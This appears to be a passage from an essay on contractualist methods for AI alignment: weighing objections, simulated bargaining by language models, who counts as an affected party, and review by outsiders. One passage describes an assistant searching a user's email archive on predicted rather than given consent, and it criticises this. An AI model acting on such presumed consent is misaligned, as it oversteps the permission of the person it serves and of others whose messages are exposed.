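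Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, propose a formal model of Scanlon's test for machines in the home. In their example, a machine must decide whether to tell one person that another, perhaps their partner, has secretly smoked a cigarette. The smoker's privacy objection has a weight of 3, and the partner's interest in making informed choices has a weight of 2. The stronger objection wins, so the machine keeps the secret. It would do the same if ten housemates each had an interest of weight 2, because the model never adds up different people's reasons.

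This is a worked example, not an experiment. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect designers would usually set the weights or infer them from context. If people set their own, they could manipulate the result, as the partner could here just by claiming a weight of 4.

Other evidence suggests that language models can be poor negotiators. Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had pairs of models negotiate contracts in ordinary language, including one for catering. In one test setting, only 3 of 9 pairings reached terms that benefited both sides, and a simple rule of thumb did better than the models. Predicting what other people would agree to is a different task from negotiating, but a model that misses mutually beneficial terms when it negotiates may also miss them when it simulates other people's agreement.

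### Who the parties are

In Levine and colleagues' simulated bargaining, the model begins by listing everyone involved. For the email story, DeepSeek R1 listed Chloe, the project's director, the team, the company and its clients. It didn't list the other people whose private messages might be in her archive.

The choice of whom to count as a party can change the result. Suppose the towns of Alder and Birch buy a system to control the gates on their river, and it maximises the product of its customers' gains. It chooses plan P, which leaves the town of Cedar almost without water. If the system also counts Cedar as a party, P and an alternative, Q, no longer qualify as mutual benefit because Cedar loses under both. A third plan, R, gives Alder and Birch gains of 2 and 1 and leaves Cedar no better or worse off. Its product is 2 × 1 × 0 = 0, so the product rule now protects Cedar but scores a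 harmless improvement the same as no agreement. Comparing the towns' complaints, as Scanlon would, still favours R.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses the competing claims of users, developers and society, and asks who should set the rules for settling them. Users are the easiest to include because they are already talking to the system. Developers also have legitimate claims, for instance that nobody should use their product to commit fraud. But a developer that writes the rules has an advantage over every other party. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that Anthropic has acknowledged developers' "outsized role" in choosing their models' principles. The paper argues that alignment always serves a particular group's preferences, and that models may demean, stereotype or leave out people outside that group.

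Non-users can have as much at stake as users do. A pedestrian who never accepted a self-driving car company's terms of service could still be killed because of what the car is programmed to prioritize. People affected by a system chosen in another country are in a similar position. This is a new case of what Sen calls exclusionary neglect. A company that sells the same assistant around the world can hardly defend consulting only its own country's citizens.

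Future people can't take part, and today's decisions will influence which of them exist. A trustee could still defend interests that almost any future population would have, such as being able to change or switch off a system their grandparents chose. For people who are alive but absent, a representative from their own group is better than a trustee or a model. Someone from Cedar knows what the town uses its water for, and can complain if the others misrepresent her.

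### Asking people and simulating them

Whether a simulation can replace consulting the affected people depends on why they should decide. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) distinguish two reasons for letting them decide instead of deferring to moral experts. Their participation may produce better outcomes, or it may prevent illegitimate authority and coercion. An accurate simulation could help produce better outcomes, but it can't give anyone legitimate authority because the people it depicts haven't agreed to anything.

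The neighbours had consented to the New Year's Eve party, whereas the assistant only predicted that Chloe would consent to a search of her archive. If the prediction is right, she may be grateful, but she still has a complaint if the assistant could have waited for her answer. Her complaint is much stronger if the prediction is wrong.

Real people can also say things that the designers didn't think to include. The lodger might tell the siblings that their father promised her the attic until spring. A simulated lodger would mention this only if the model already had that information. But consultation takes time, and the people who turn up may not be typical of those affected.

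Researchers could test a simulation by having it predict which terms particular people would accept, then asking those people. Levine and colleagues didn't run this test. Without such a test, simulated consent is safest for small decisions that people can reverse, provided the system tells them what it assumed on their behalf.

### Parties who propose and outsiders who check

A combined procedure could start with the parties proposing terms, through real representatives where possible and simulated ones elsewhere. People with no stake would then look for interests the parties had left out and mistakes they all shared. These outsiders could send the terms back with questions, but the parties would make the final decision.

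Representatives of two towns, Alder and Birch, might first agree on plan Q for the river. A reviewer from another valley asks who lives downstream, so Cedar joins the talks and the three towns switch to plan R. The engineer then asks how they know that the river refills every spring. If their measurements show that it doesn't, they have to rework all the plans.

Levine and colleagues propose something similar, in which AI debaters represent different stakeholders and a human committee accepts or rejects the bargain. Developers could then train models on the accepted bargains. The committee's acceptance can give the terms some authority if its members represent the people affected. Members with no stake are closer to Smith's spectators, and their acceptance is only evidence that the terms are fair.

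Levine and colleagues also mention modelling an impartial spectator as a possible shortcut to predicting the agreement people would reach. This reverses Smith's view of the spectator. Under this approach, if the friend suggests £60,000 and the siblings would have settled on £130,000 by bargaining, the friend has made a bad prediction. In the combined procedure, her lower figure would give the siblings a reason to ask whether they had forgotten the nursing.

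The outside judges shouldn't be copies of the model that simulated the parties. A model that assumes daughters nurse for free could write this assumption into both siblings' arguments and then fail to flag it when judging the result. Human reviewers from different societies would be safer. If designers use models as judges, they can at least apply the story-swapping check to find those that favour whoever presents the case.

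The evidence for the parts of this procedure is uneven.

| Part | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People choose a principle behind a veil | Weidinger and colleagues found more support for helping the worst-off in four of five studies, but one person chose for each group |
| One model simulates a bargain | Levine and colleagues found nearly perfect agreement with their own answers, without checking real people's |
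| Models negotiate with each other | Kleiman-Weiner found mutual benefit in only 3 of 9 pairings in one setting |
| A machine compares individual objections | Marcos-Vidal and colleagues give a worked example |
| AI debaters bargain before a human committee | A proposal by Levine and colleagues, without a test |
| Outsiders look for missing parties and shared errors | A proposal, without a test of the combined procedure |

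Researchers could test what outsiders contribute by giving groups a dispute like the one over the river, but omitting Cedar from the instructions and including a false belief about the water. Some groups would negotiate alone, some would have a model review their terms, and others would have reviewers from elsewhere do so. The researchers could then count how often each kind of group noticed the missing town and questioned the false belief.

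They would also need to see what the groups did next. Alder and Birch profit from leaving Cedar out, so they might read the reviewer's question and sign Q anyway. To prevent this, a court or legislature would have to give Cedar the right to refuse.
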